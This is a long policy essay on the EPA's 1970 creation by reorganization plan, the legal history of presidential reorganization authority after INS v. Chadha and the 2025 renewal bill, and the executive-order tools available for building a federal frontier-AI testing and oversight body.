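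Most of the increase in Refuse Act prosecutions, however, came before the EPA existed. The government brought an average of 43 a year from fiscal 1964 to fiscal 1969, and 129 in fiscal 1970, which ended on June 30, 1970, before Nixon sent the plan to Congress. It brought about 159 in the first 11 months of the next fiscal year, which included the EPA's first six months. Government lawyers were already responding to public concern, and the new agency continued their work.

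Congress has a stronger claim than the reorganization to credit for the progress on air pollution. Three years under the 1967 act produced no approved state plan, while eight months under the 1970 act produced national standards, a complete set of regions and the first approvals. The EPA was also new in those months, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the act from those of the reorganization. But much of the progress came from deadlines and powers that no reorganization plan could have given the agency. Congress was already working on the air bill before the EPA opened, and if the House had voted down the plan, HEW would probably have received most of the same powers.

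The case is less clear for the later laws, because the EPA helped to bring some of them about:

- In November 1974 the agency released a survey that found 66 organic chemicals in New Orleans's water supply. The drinking water bill had been stuck since 1973, and Resources' *Toxic Waters* credits findings like these with helping it pass.
- Russell Train, who succeeded Ruckelshaus in 1973, led the lobbying for the toxic substances law.
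- Chuck Elkins told the EPA Alumni Association that its hazardous waste program began as an internal budget exercise. Officials asked whether solid waste caused any health problems that would justify more money.

Agriculture, Interior or HEW might have supported each of these laws, but none of the three departments had pollution control as its main job. It seems that Congress gave the EPA most of its power, and that the plan created a single agency to receive that power, with staff who had reason to ask for more.

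### The cost of separate laws

Congress kept giving the EPA its powers in separate laws, and the agency's structure followed those laws. By the mid-1970s it would have been very difficult to finish organizing the EPA by function, as the Ash Council had wanted. Each law had its own deadlines and legal test, and a court could hold the Administrator to them.

The EPA's programs used different tests. The 1970 air law based the main national standards on protecting health, without regard to cost. The 1972 water law based many limits on what treatment technology could achieve. For pesticides, the agency weighed risks against benefits, as Ruckelshaus did for DDT. Officials could therefore reach different answers about how much pollution was acceptable from the same factory, depending on whether it went into the air or the water.

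This left part of the original problem unsolved. One agency now dealt with both a factory's smoke and the sludge from its scrubbers, so the officials could talk to each other more easily. But no law required any of them to find the option that did the least harm overall.

The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit body chartered by Congress, made a similar criticism in a 1995 report that Congress had requested. It found that the EPA had no coherent mission in law and that a patchwork of detailed statutes made it hard for the agency to spend money on the most serious risks. It urged the EPA to end the separation between its air, water and waste offices. It also urged Congress to combine the laws and give the agency a clear statutory mission.

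In the late 1980s the Conservation Foundation drafted a single environmental statute to replace the separate ones. Terry Davies, who had served on the Ash Council's staff, led the work. Congress did not take it up, partly because several committees had a stake in the existing laws. The chairman at Ruckelshaus's confirmation hearing had invited the leaders of four other Senate committees to take part, and a single statute would have required some of them to give up control of a program. Environmental groups also had reason to worry that opening every law at once would let opponents weaken them.

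Making the EPA a cabinet department looked easier because it did not require rewriting the pollution laws. Congress came close twice:

- **1990:** The House passed a bill by 371 to 55, but it included an independent bureau of environmental statistics that the White House opposed. The bill died in the Senate.
- **1993 and 1994:** The Senate passed a bill by 79 to 15, after adding a requirement that the new department compare the risks and costs of its rules. House leaders tried to prevent a vote on a similar amendment. In February 1994 the House rejected their terms for the debate by 227 to 191, and the bill never reached a final vote.

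Most members of Congress were willing to give the EPA the title of department. The bills to do so failed because they were also a rare chance to change how the agency made decisions, and members disagreed about that. In its 1990 retrospective, the EPA called it inevitable that some future Congress would make it a department, but none has done so.

### Whether a mission statute would have helped

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that the missing statute did little harm, because the program laws are so detailed that a general instruction to protect the environment would have added little. The 1970 air law was 41 pages long, and its 1990 successor had more than 700. These laws specify what the Administrator must regulate, by when and under what test, and they let citizens sue if the agency does not act. Train recalled Supreme Court Justice Byron White telling him, "Your name is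 on a thousand lawsuits."

This argument is convincing about power. Vague laws would have been much easier for a reluctant Administrator to ignore, and easier for companies to challenge. A mission statute alone also probably wouldn't have unified the programs, because specific duties in the air and water laws would usually have overridden it in a conflict. Congress would have had to change the program laws as well.

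Even when a detailed law required the EPA to issue guidelines, the White House and other officials could still influence their content. A summary of Senate hearings in the Congressional Record's *Extensions of Remarks* reports that the White House, the Office of Management and Budget and the Commerce Department played a major part in revising the EPA's guidelines under the 1970 air law. Commerce worked through the council of industry representatives that Secretary Stans had championed in 1970.

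The reply is also weak on priorities. When every law has its own deadlines, money tends to go to the program with the most urgent lawsuit, which may not be the one with the worst problem. Elkins recalled that by the late 1970s the agency was missing all the deadlines in its new programs. A mission statute could at least have given the Administrator a legal basis for choosing among them.

### How easily an Administrator can rearrange the agency

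The plan has the force of law, so a president cannot simply abolish the EPA. Congress confirmed that status for past plans in 1984. The agency's internal structure has much less protection. The plan provides for an Administrator, a deputy and up to five assistant administrators, but names no offices for air, water, enforcement or research. Section 3 lets the Administrator assign any transferred function to any officer, employee or unit of the agency.

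This flexibility was useful at first because Ruckelshaus could combine and regroup programs from several departments without asking Congress to approve each change. But a later Administrator could use the same freedom to weaken a program, especially if the White House helped through the budget. Under Anne Gorsuch, who took over in 1981, the EPA lost 23% of its staff and halved the number of cases it referred to the Justice Department. The pollution laws stayed in force throughout. Ruckelshaus returned in 1983, and the agency hired 2,000 people.

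In a more recent example, the EPA announced in July 2025 that it would eliminate its Office of Research and Development, which ran the agency's main laboratories and studied the health effects of pollution. A smaller Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, inside the Administrator's office, would take over some of the work, and other scientists would move to the program offices. The closure was part of wider cuts that the EPA expected would reduce its staff from 16,155 in January 2025 to 12,448.

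The agency said the changes would save money and connect research more closely to its legal duties. Critics feared that scientists would be less independent if they worked for the officials who wrote the rules. The research office was also one of the few large parts of the agency organized by function, as the Ash Council had wanted. Sending its scientists to the program offices divides the EPA further by type of pollution.

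The plan did not mention a research office, so closing one did not require changing the plan. An organic statute could have established the office by name, and the Administrator would then have needed Congress's agreement to abolish it. That requirement could also have prevented useful reorganizations.

Section 3 lets the Administrator decide who performs a function, but not whether to perform it. The Clean Air Act, for example, still requires the EPA to run a research program on air pollution. The Administrator has a strong legal basis for reassigning that work but can be sued for stopping it. The agency can, however, do much less research than before without clearly breaking the law. Congress's main remedy is to set aside money for the work and insist that the EPA spend it.

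## How reorganization authority ended and what renewing it would allow

The EPA plan took effect because neither chamber of Congress voted against it. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not use that kind of veto, which cast doubt on every agency and transfer that presidents had made by plan. The next year Congress ratified the old plans and wrote a new procedure for future ones, but the president's power to submit plans expired on December 31, 1984. Several presidents have tried to revive it.

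### The immigration case that ended the one-house veto

Jagdish Rai Chadha was born in Kenya, held a British passport and came to the United States in 1966 on a student visa. He stayed after the visa expired in 1972, and the immigration service moved to deport him. In June 1974 an immigration judge suspended the deportation because Chadha had lived in the country for more than seven years, was of good character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. The law let either chamber of Congress overrule a suspension by passing a resolution.

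The House did so on December 16, 1975, three days before its deadline. Representative Eilberg, who chaired the immigration subcommittee, told members that the committee had reviewed 340 cases and that Chadha and five others did not meet the hardship test. Members had no printed copy of the resolution and passed it without debate or a recorded vote. It did not go to the Senate or the president.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in an opinion by Chief Justice Warren Burger for six of the nine justices. Burger reasoned that the House had in effect made law. Without the veto clause, Congress could have forced the Attorney General to deport Chadha only by passing a statute, which under the Constitution needs the approval of both chambers and must then go to the president to sign or veto. The ruling reached far beyond immigration. Congress had put some form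 of legislative veto into nearly 200 laws since the mid-1930s, according to the Second Circuit appeals court's decision in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. CBS, Inc* (1984).

The House had used its veto against Chadha, while a reorganization plan such as the EPA's became law because neither chamber used its veto. But in a footnote, Burger also rejected turning "Executive proposals into law by mere silence." Representative Jack Brooks had been making much the same objection to reorganization plans for years.

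### The employers who challenged a transferred power

The doubt about plans soon reached the lower courts. In 1978, a plan by President Carter had moved enforcement of the Equal Pay Act and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act from the Labor Department to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). After *Chadha*, employers sued under those laws argued that the EEOC had no power to sue them.

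The insurer Allstate was one of them. The EEOC had accused it of paying female supervisors and underwriters less than men in the same jobs. In *EEOC v. Allstate Ins. Co.* (1983), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi ruled for the company. The judge held that the one-house veto in the Reorganization Act of 1977 was unconstitutional, even though neither chamber had used it against Carter's plan. He then had to decide whether the veto was severable from the rest of the act, which usually depends on whether Congress would have passed the rest on its own. He thought Congress would never have given a president such broad power without keeping a check on it, so he concluded that the whole act was void and the EEOC had never validly received its authority.

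In June 1984, the Supreme Court dismissed the EEOC's direct appeal for lack of jurisdiction in *E.E.O.C. v. Allstate Ins. Co.* Burger dissented and wanted the Court to hear arguments. He noted that the House had rejected a resolution against Carter's plan, as it had with the EPA plan in 1970. The court in Mississippi had ruled against the transfer despite that vote.

The appeals courts disagreed. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi, held that the veto was severable and upheld the EEOC's authority. The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Muller Optical Company v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* stressed that Carter's plan had only moved an existing power, without enlarging or reducing the government's power over companies. But in August 1984 the Second Circuit ruled against the EEOC in an age discrimination case against the broadcaster CBS. A district court also dismissed an equal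 pay suit against Westinghouse, according to *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Westinghouse Electric Corp*.

The Second Circuit relied mainly on what members of Congress had said in 1977. The House committee had called the veto "the key provision" of the bill, and had accepted the risk that a court might strike it down. Representative Drinan had warned that the whole act would fall if the veto did, yet Congress left out the usual clause that keeps the rest of a law in force if one part is struck down. The EEOC argued that Congress had since approved the transfer by funding its enforcement of the age law. The court disagreed, because members voting on a spending bill are entitled to assume that the programs in it are lawful.

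The Second Circuit had the better evidence of what Congress wanted, but its ruling could have been very disruptive because the EEOC had 111 age discrimination cases and 69 equal pay cases pending. The court therefore put its judgment on hold until December 31, 1984, to give Congress time to fix the problem.

Nixon sent the EPA plan under the 1949 act, not the 1977 act, but both had a one-house veto, so a polluter could have tried the same argument against the EPA. The EPA was less exposed than the EEOC because by 1984 most of its important powers came from laws Congress had passed after the agency opened. Its limits on radiation outside nuclear plants were probably the most vulnerable, since the EPA had received that authority through the plan.

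Congress settled the matter with *Public Law 98-532* (1984), which President Reagan signed on October 19. It has two operative sentences. The first "ratifies and affirms as law" every plan that the government had carried out under the 1977 act or any earlier reorganization statute. The second treats everything officials had done under those plans as if Congress had expressly approved the reorganization. The EEOC then asked the Second Circuit to withdraw its opinion, since the new law had ratified the plan in dispute. The law does not name the EPA, but it covers the 1970 plan, which both chambers and a president had now approved, 14 years after Nixon sent it.

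### A new procedure that no president used

Congress also changed how future plans would take effect. Brooks introduced the bill that did this, H.R. 1314, in February 1983, four months before the *Chadha* decision, although it is often described as a response to that decision. The Reagan administration was arguing in *Chadha* that legislative vetoes were unconstitutional, so it could not easily ask for one in the reorganization law. John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later Chief Justice, wrote in a memo of April 4, 1983 (Reagan Library, *JGR/Reorganization Authorization* file) that the administration's position on vetoes was "coming home to roost," because the bill would make it much harder for a president to reorganize anything.

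Reagan signed the *Reorganization Act Amendments of 1984* on November 8, 1984. They made these main changes:

- A plan takes effect only if both chambers pass a joint resolution of approval and the president signs it.
- If either chamber fails to act within 90 days of session, the plan fails.
- A committee has 75 days to report the resolution. After that, the resolution moves to the full chamber without the committee's report.
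- The president can amend the plan during the first 60 days, up from 30 under the 1977 act.
- A plan cannot rename a department, or create a new agency outside the existing departments and independent agencies.

A plan still had some advantages over an ordinary bill, because the limits on committee delay, debate and amendments remained.

Reagan never had a realistic chance to use the new procedure. The authority lasted 53 days, from November 8 to December 31, 1984, and a president could send a plan only while Congress was in session. The Senate had adjourned for the year on October 12, the day after it passed the bill, and did not return until January 3, 1985. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the authority's short duration may be one reason the bill caused so little controversy in the Senate.

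### The EPA plan under today's section 905

The 1984 rules are still in the federal code but have no effect. The House Manual for the current Congress prints them with the original deadline. The table shows whether the EPA plan would meet each limit in section 905 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code if a president sent it to Congress today.

| Limit in section 905 | The 1970 EPA plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
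| Cannot create, rename, abolish, transfer or merge departments, or abolish, transfer or merge whole independent regulatory agencies | The EPA was not a department, and the Atomic Energy Commission kept most of its work | Passes |
| Cannot keep an agency alive past its legal end | The plan extended no agency's life | Passes |
| Cannot keep a function alive past its legal end | The plan moved functions with their existing limits | Passes |
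| Cannot give an agency a function that the law does not expressly authorize | Most functions came from named statutes, but the basis for the radiation standards was unclear | Passes, with some doubt about radiation |
| Cannot create a new agency outside an existing department or independent agency | The EPA was exactly that | Fails |
| Cannot lengthen a term of office | The Administrator had no fixed term | Passes |
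| Must keep to one logically consistent subject | The plan dealt with pollution, and Nixon proposed NOAA separately | Passes |
| Must reach Congress by December 31, 1984 | A plan sent today would be too late | Fails |

The Atomic Energy Commission is a close case under the first limit. Congress added the protection for independent regulatory agencies in 1977, but according to the Senate report on that change, a plan could still take a function from such an agency if this did not amount to abolishing the agency. The EPA plan took only the authority over radiation outside nuclear sites from the Commission.

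Congress could extend the deadline by changing a date in two sections of the code. But the limit on new agencies, which Congress added in section 5 of the 1984 amendments, would still bar the EPA plan. Draft testimony by Reagan's budget office, dated April 6, 1983, named the EPA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency as agencies that a president could not have created under the bill. According to Roberts's memo, the office had planned to object to this limit. The draft called it a significant constraint but did not ask Congress to remove it, and said the administration did not foresee needing any new agencies.

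Roberts thought the limit hardly mattered because a plan that needed the approval of both chambers was much like any other bill, and a president who wanted a new agency could send Congress a bill instead. Congress does have the legal power to create any agency by ordinary law. But Roberts acknowledged that a plan had scheduling advantages in Congress. Those advantages could decide the outcome on a disputed subject such as AI regulation, because an ordinary bill can face a Senate filibuster, which usually takes 60 votes to end, while a plan would need only a simple majority.

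If Congress only extended the expiration date of the reorganization authority, a president could still propose moving AI functions from several agencies into a new bureau in the Commerce Department. The bureau would report to a secretary who also promotes American industry, the kind of conflict the Ash Council wanted to avoid for pollution. The president could also propose moving the functions to an existing independent agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, if that agency's own laws provided suitable staff and procedures.

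A bolder president might try to turn an existing independent agency into an AI regulator by moving AI work into it, moving its old work elsewhere and renaming it. Section 904 lets a plan rename an agency, and the 1984 ban on renaming covers only departments. The Carter administration tried something similar. It wanted a Department of Natural Resources but could not create a department by plan, so it proposed renaming the Interior Department and adding the Forest Service and NOAA to it. That effort failed, and it is why Congress banned renaming departments in 1984. A renamed agency would face a similar objection, because section 905 prohibits reorganizations that have "the effect of" creating a new agency, as well as those that create one openly.

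Congress has revived the authority once since 1984. In November 1995 it let the president submit one plan for the Transportation Department's surface transportation programs, despite the expired deadline, but he never did. The law waived only the deadline, so the limit on new agencies still applied. Congress could pass a similar exception for AI, but it would also have to waive that limit to let the plan make the new regulator a separate agency.

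### Failed attempts to renew the authority

The table shows the main attempts, based on the 2025 report by the Congressional Research Service.

| President | Proposal | Would it have allowed a new free-standing agency? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan, 1985 to 1987 | Renew the 1984 version until the end of 1988 | No | A Senate hearing in 1986 |
| George W. Bush, 2002 to 2004 | Permanent authority, which the House limited to intelligence agencies | Yes, for intelligence | Passed the House, removed in talks with the Senate |
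| Obama, 2012 to 2016 | Two years, for plans that would cut costs or the number of agencies | Yes | A Senate hearing in 2012 |
| Trump, 2018 | Similar to Obama's proposal | Yes | A Senate committee approved it, but the Senate did not vote |

A 2001 Congressional Research Service report states that no president had asked for renewal since 1984, but the later report corrects this by citing Reagan's budget requests. The elder George Bush, Clinton and Biden apparently did not ask for it, although the Clinton administration's 1993 review of government performance recommended it.

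Reagan made a modest case for renewal in his budget for 1986. He said he had not had a chance to use the authority Congress had just given him, and argued that presidents needed flexibility in organizing the government. Congress held a hearing on a bill but took no further action.

George W. Bush asked for permanent reorganization authority after the September 11, 2001 attacks. At a House hearing in 2003, supporters including the House majority leader and the deputy director of the budget office argued that the government had become too large and complex to improve through ordinary legislation, and pointed to earlier successes under the authority. Two unions of federal employees objected that a fast track would deprive workers and the public of the chance to settle their differences while Congress wrote the law. In 2004 the House included a version of the authority for intelligence agencies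 in a larger bill. That version would have repealed all seven limits in section 905(a) and explicitly allowed new agencies.

In January 2012, Barack Obama wanted to combine six agencies that dealt with business and trade. He argued that the government kept adding new layers without removing old ones because congressional committees fought to protect their territory and lobbyists fought to keep arrangements they knew how to use. The senior minority member of the Senate committee was skeptical, pointing out that Congress had recently created the Department of Homeland Security and reorganized the intelligence agencies through ordinary laws. An administration witness replied that the department was a response to a crisis and did not show that Congress could reorganize the government in calmer times.

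The witness's argument is fair for merging trade offices, which few voters would demand, but it is weaker for creating a new regulator. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by ordinary law in 2010, after the financial crisis. If a serious accident made the public want a regulator for frontier AI, Congress would be acting under conditions in which it has created agencies before. Speed would still matter, but Congress might not need a reorganization plan to act quickly.

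The 2018 bill came closer to passing than Obama's and had support from both parties in committee. The committee had accepted a minority member's amendment that would have required three-fifths of the Senate to approve a plan, unless at least five senators from each party sponsored it. A partisan plan would then have needed as many votes as ending a filibuster. The amendment probably made the bill easier for the minority to accept, but it also gave a president much less reason to want it.

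That bargain points to a broader reason renewal has been difficult. Since *Chadha*, a president has had to persuade Congress first to grant the authority and then to approve each plan. The 2001 Congressional Research Service report raised the question of whether the executive branch would still find the authority worth having.

Congress could make the authority more valuable without bringing back the one-house veto by letting plans take effect unless both chambers passed a joint resolution of disapproval. The president could veto that resolution, so opponents would probably need two-thirds of each chamber to block a plan. Franklin Roosevelt had similar power under the 1933 law. This procedure would raise a different constitutional question, whether Congress had handed over too much of its lawmaking power. Courts have upheld reorganization laws against this objection, and one that did so in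 1984 described the president's role as "essentially organizational." A plan that only moved existing functions, like the EPA plan, would be much easier to defend than one that abolished functions set by law.

### The Reorganizing Government Act of 2025

The latest attempt began on February 13, 2025, when Representative James Comer of Kentucky introduced H.R. 1295 and a senator introduced a matching bill, S. 583. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform approved an amended version of the House bill 23 to 20 on March 25, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 1295*. The House bill went onto the Union Calendar, a list of bills awaiting action by the full House, on January 27, 2026.

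The text that the committee reported, *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025*, keeps the requirement for a joint resolution of approval. It would make these changes:

- Presidents could send plans until December 31, 2026.
- Plans could abolish, transfer or merge cabinet departments and independent regulatory agencies.
- Plans could abolish enforcement functions and statutory programs.
- The purposes of a plan could include reducing the number of federal employees, cutting the cost of complying with regulations, and ending operations that do not serve the public interest.
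- A plan could not cause a net increase in federal workers or spending.

Most of this is designed to make the government smaller. President Trump was already cutting and reorganizing agencies when the committee voted, and the Congressional Research Service notes that renewed authority might make this easier. Supporters of renewal generally argue that a president is better placed than Congress to plan changes across the whole government, because its members seldom agree on them.

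Connolly (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, replied that Republicans were finally admitting that Trump and his adviser Elon Musk had no legal authority to "delete" agencies. He argued that Republicans wanted to bypass the normal process because such cuts could never pass through it. In a fact sheet, House Oversight Democrats called the proposed procedure "filibuster-proof" and objected to removing limits on what a plan could abolish.

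The complaint about the filibuster is accurate, because a bare majority in each chamber could abolish a regulator that the Senate's rules now protect. But the president could not abolish one alone. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 1295, Reorganizing Government Act of 2025* likewise notes, in its budget analysis, that any plan would depend on future legislation.

### Whether the 2025 bill would allow another EPA

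The bill seems at first to let a reorganization plan create a new agency. It deletes the first paragraph of section 905(a), which bars plans from creating new departments, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that a plan could therefore create one. It would be odd to let a president propose a department but not a smaller agency.

However, the bill keeps the separate limit on new agencies as paragraph 4, with one term changed. Present law prohibits a "new agency" outside an existing department or independent agency, and the bill would change "new agency" to "new executive department". Whether the bill would allow a new agency outside existing ones therefore depends on what "executive department" means.

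The bill defines "executive department" to include any "agency, or independent establishment of the United States." Paragraph 4 therefore still prohibits a new agency that is not part of an existing body, and the EPA plan would fail again. If the term had its ordinary legal meaning, which covers only the 15 cabinet departments, the limit would not apply to a smaller agency, and a president could propose another EPA.

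On this reading, paragraph 4 would also seem to prohibit the new cabinet departments that the Congressional Research Service thinks the bill allows, because a new department would not be part of an existing body either. The Service's report does not discuss paragraph 4. The bill replaces "agency" with "executive department" throughout the chapter, so the drafters may not have noticed the effect on this paragraph. A president's lawyers could argue that Congress would not have deleted one ban on new departments only to leave another in place.

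The stronger argument is still that the bill would not permit a new independent agency. The definition is explicit, and the drafters could have followed the proposals of 2012 and 2018, which had removed the limit. But the definition also covers any "office or officer of the executive branch," so a plan could arguably attach a new agency to an office in the White House. Such an agency would be outside the cabinet departments, as the EPA is, but much closer to the president's staff.

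Under the ban on net growth, a plan could move existing employees and their budgets, but it would also have to offset any new managers and specialists with cuts elsewhere. The bill does not explain how to measure an increase or who would decide. The Congressional Research Service expects that a president and the Congressional Budget Office could disagree about the same plan.

The EPA plan could have caused such a dispute. The Ash Council expected spending to double, but Nixon could have argued that most of the increase came from sewage grants he had requested separately. A frontier AI regulator would have more trouble if it needed many technical experts the government did not already employ. A plan could not add them without savings, although Congress could later pay for them through an ordinary spending bill.

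The bill also keeps the rule that a plan cannot give an agency a function the law does not already authorize. A president could propose abolishing a regulator's enforcement powers but not giving it a new power to license AI models. This rule is a more serious obstacle to building a regulator than the limit on new agencies, because it would apply wherever the regulator was placed.

In June 2026, the *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us still listed the bill's January 27 placement on the calendar as the latest action. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the president would have less than a month to send a plan, so Congress would need to extend the deadline for the new authority to be of much use.

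## What a president can build for AI without reorganization authority

While the reorganization authority remains lapsed, a president can still create offices, reassign staff and give agencies new tasks, usually by executive order, a written instruction to officials in the executive branch. Much of the federal government's work on frontier AI has grown this way. These actions are quick and need no vote in Congress, but unlike the EPA plan, they cannot transfer legal powers that Congress gave to one department.

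### The tools and their limits

A president can set up an office in the White House or tell a department head to set one up. After September 11, 2001, George W. Bush created an Office of Homeland Security by executive order and put Tom Ridge in charge. Ridge could coordinate other agencies but did not run them. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security by ordinary law the following year.

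An AI office created only by executive order has no power over private companies unless a statute grants it. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. The Constitution also requires an official who exercises significant legal authority to hold a post that Congress established. The head of such an AI office could give advice and run tests, but probably could not issue binding rules.

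Section 301 of Title 3 of the U.S. Code also lets a president assign functions that the law gives to the president personally to the head of a department or agency, or to another official whom the Senate has confirmed. The president must do so in writing, publish the assignment in the Federal Register and remain responsible for the result. The assigned functions can include power over companies. President Biden's AI order of October 2023, for example, directed the Commerce Department to use the president's authority under the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. Section 301 covers only the president's own functions, so a president cannot use it to move a power that Congress gave to the Secretary of Energy or the Federal Trade Commission.

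A secretary often has more freedom than the president to reorganize a single department. At Commerce, Reorganization Plan No. 5 of 1950 gave the secretary nearly all the functions of the department's other officers and agencies. The secretary can assign those functions to anyone in the department and move staff and unspent money to match. A secretary could use the plan to put Commerce's AI testers and export control officials under one person, but not to add powers from Defense or Energy. Congress normally requires Commerce to notify the appropriations committees before spending money to reorganize or rename an office.

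Agencies can lend each other staff, but seldom for free. The General Accounting Office ruled in 1985 that an unpaid loan generally misuses the lender's appropriation, because Congress meant that money for the lender's own work. It allowed exceptions when the work was closely related to the lender's or the cost was trivial. The White House Office can borrow an employee for up to 180 days in a fiscal year before it must start paying. Another law lets presidents create temporary organizations for specific projects of up to three years, and these can borrow staff without charge. Trump used that law for part of the Department of Government Efficiency in 2025.

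Under the Economy Act, one agency can pay another to do work for it. The Education Department stretched this idea in November 2025, when it signed agreements for four other departments to help run many of its programs. Education kept formal legal responsibility, but critics objected that Congress had assigned the programs to Education. An AI office could buy computer security tests from the National Security Agency (NSA) with much less controversy, since the purchase would not give either agency new power.

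### The one-year limit on borrowed money

A president could try to combine these tools to create an AI agency by order, staff it from several departments and let them share the cost. After the agency's first year, however, section 1347 of Title 31 would bar it from using money that Congress provided for other purposes unless Congress had specifically funded the agency or authorized the spending.

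The rule dates from 1944. Franklin Roosevelt had created a Fair Employment Practice Committee by executive order to fight racial discrimination in war industries. Senator Richard Russell of Georgia, who opposed the committee, sponsored the rule so that the committee and similar bodies would have to ask Congress for money. The committee closed in 1946 after Congress stopped funding it.

If a later agency has substantially the same duties as one created by executive order, the law counts its age from the creation of the first, so a president cannot reset an agency's age by renaming it. Section 1347 also generally stops another agency from paying to carry on the same work. A separate provision, which Congress repeats in its annual spending laws, bars agencies from jointly financing boards, councils and similar groups unless a statute specifically approves it.

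The limit matters less for an office that does its parent department's work with that department's money, which is the form most federal AI bodies have taken. It would matter a great deal for a free-standing agency like the EPA. The EPA did not need to borrow in 1970 because unspent money moved to it along with its functions.

### The fight over the 2025 reorganization order

In February 2025, Trump ordered agencies to prepare for large-scale layoffs, testing how far a president could reorganize without the lapsed authority. The White House budget office and the government's personnel office then sent agencies a memo telling them to submit plans for cutting staff and reorganizing. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), other unions, nonprofit groups and several local governments sued in federal court in San Francisco.

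In May 2025 Judge Susan Illston blocked the order at about 20 agencies. Nine presidents had obtained reorganization authority from Congress, and more recent requests had failed. She treated this history as evidence of what presidents could not do alone. She reasoned that Congress creates agencies, funds them and gives them duties, so a president needs its cooperation to reorganize on such a scale. The government replied that the order only told agencies to use their existing powers over their own staff.

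On July 8, 2025, in *Trump v. AFGE*, the Supreme Court let the order go ahead for the time being, finding that the government was likely to succeed in arguing that the order and the memo were lawful. The Court expressed no view on any agency's plan, because Illston had not ruled on the plans. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result because the order told agencies to follow applicable law, but added that a president could not restructure agencies in ways that conflicted with what Congress had required. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented and would have accepted Illston's finding that the order was already producing a major restructuring that needed Congress's approval.

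The stay was to last only through the government's appeal and any later request for Supreme Court review, and the unions' suit continued in the lower courts. The Court did not decide whether presidents have a reorganization power of their own, and it did not prevent challenges to particular plans. A week earlier, a federal judge in Rhode Island had blocked parts of a reorganization at the Department of Health and Human Services.

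The ruling mainly helps a president with the early steps of building an AI regulator. An order telling agencies to plan a joint AI program, using their existing powers and following the law, would probably survive a court challenge. If an agency then handed one of its legal duties to another agency, or stopped carrying it out, a court could still find that that step violated a statute.

### A testing center with three names

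The Commerce Department set up the main federal body for testing frontier AI without a law creating it. In November 2023 it announced an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. Commerce relied on work that NIST could already do, so the institute did not depend on Biden's AI order and survived when Trump revoked it in January 2025.

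The institute needed the companies' consent to test unreleased models. In August 2024 NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not include every frontier developer or make the testing transparent to the public.

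Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither change required a law. The names reflect a change in what two administrations wanted from the center, but its legal position stayed much the same. NIST writes voluntary standards, so a center built from NIST's powers could test models and publish guidance but not order a company to do anything. The EPA's authority over solid waste was similarly limited in 1970.

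### Thirty days of voluntary access

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave most of the new work on frontier models to other agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America" as its authority and names no statute that gives the president power over AI developers.

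The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of a program with two parts, both due by August 1:

- A classified set of tests would measure how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The NSA's director would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models."
- A voluntary framework would let developers give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure. Developers would also help choose those partners.

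The lead agencies must consult NIST, among other offices, but the order does not mention CAISI, as the center was then called. The choice of the NSA makes some sense because the tests are secret and concern cyberattacks. But three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that, according to the Congressional Research Service, directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA would therefore help judge the risks of models that it also wanted to use. The Department of Agriculture had a similar conflict over pesticides before 1970.

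Section 3(c) of the order also states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A president could not have created a general licensing system by order anyway, because that would require a statute. The clause still helped companies by discouraging officials from treating the voluntary process as a condition of release.

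An earlier draft would have gone further, asking for up to 90 days of access. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that companies objected that this would slow their releases. Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

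EDUCAUSE describes the draft's 90-day review as also voluntary, so the draft would have given the government more time with a model but no power to keep it off the market. People who have called the change a retreat from an "FDA for AI" therefore exaggerate it, since the Food and Drug Administration must approve new drugs before companies can sell them.

The White House defended the voluntary approach in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, arguing that private companies lead the world in AI and that the government should work with them instead of burdening them with regulation. It contrasted this with the Biden administration's approach, which it called "top-down."

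Starting this way also lets officials learn how to test models, and how long a useful test takes, before anyone writes rules that would be hard to change. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the program as voluntary in form but as building significant institutions, including the NSA's tests and a government-managed review period.

The order has no penalty for companies that refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order's only binding instructions on computer security are CISA's directives to civilian federal agencies, which do not apply to AI developers.

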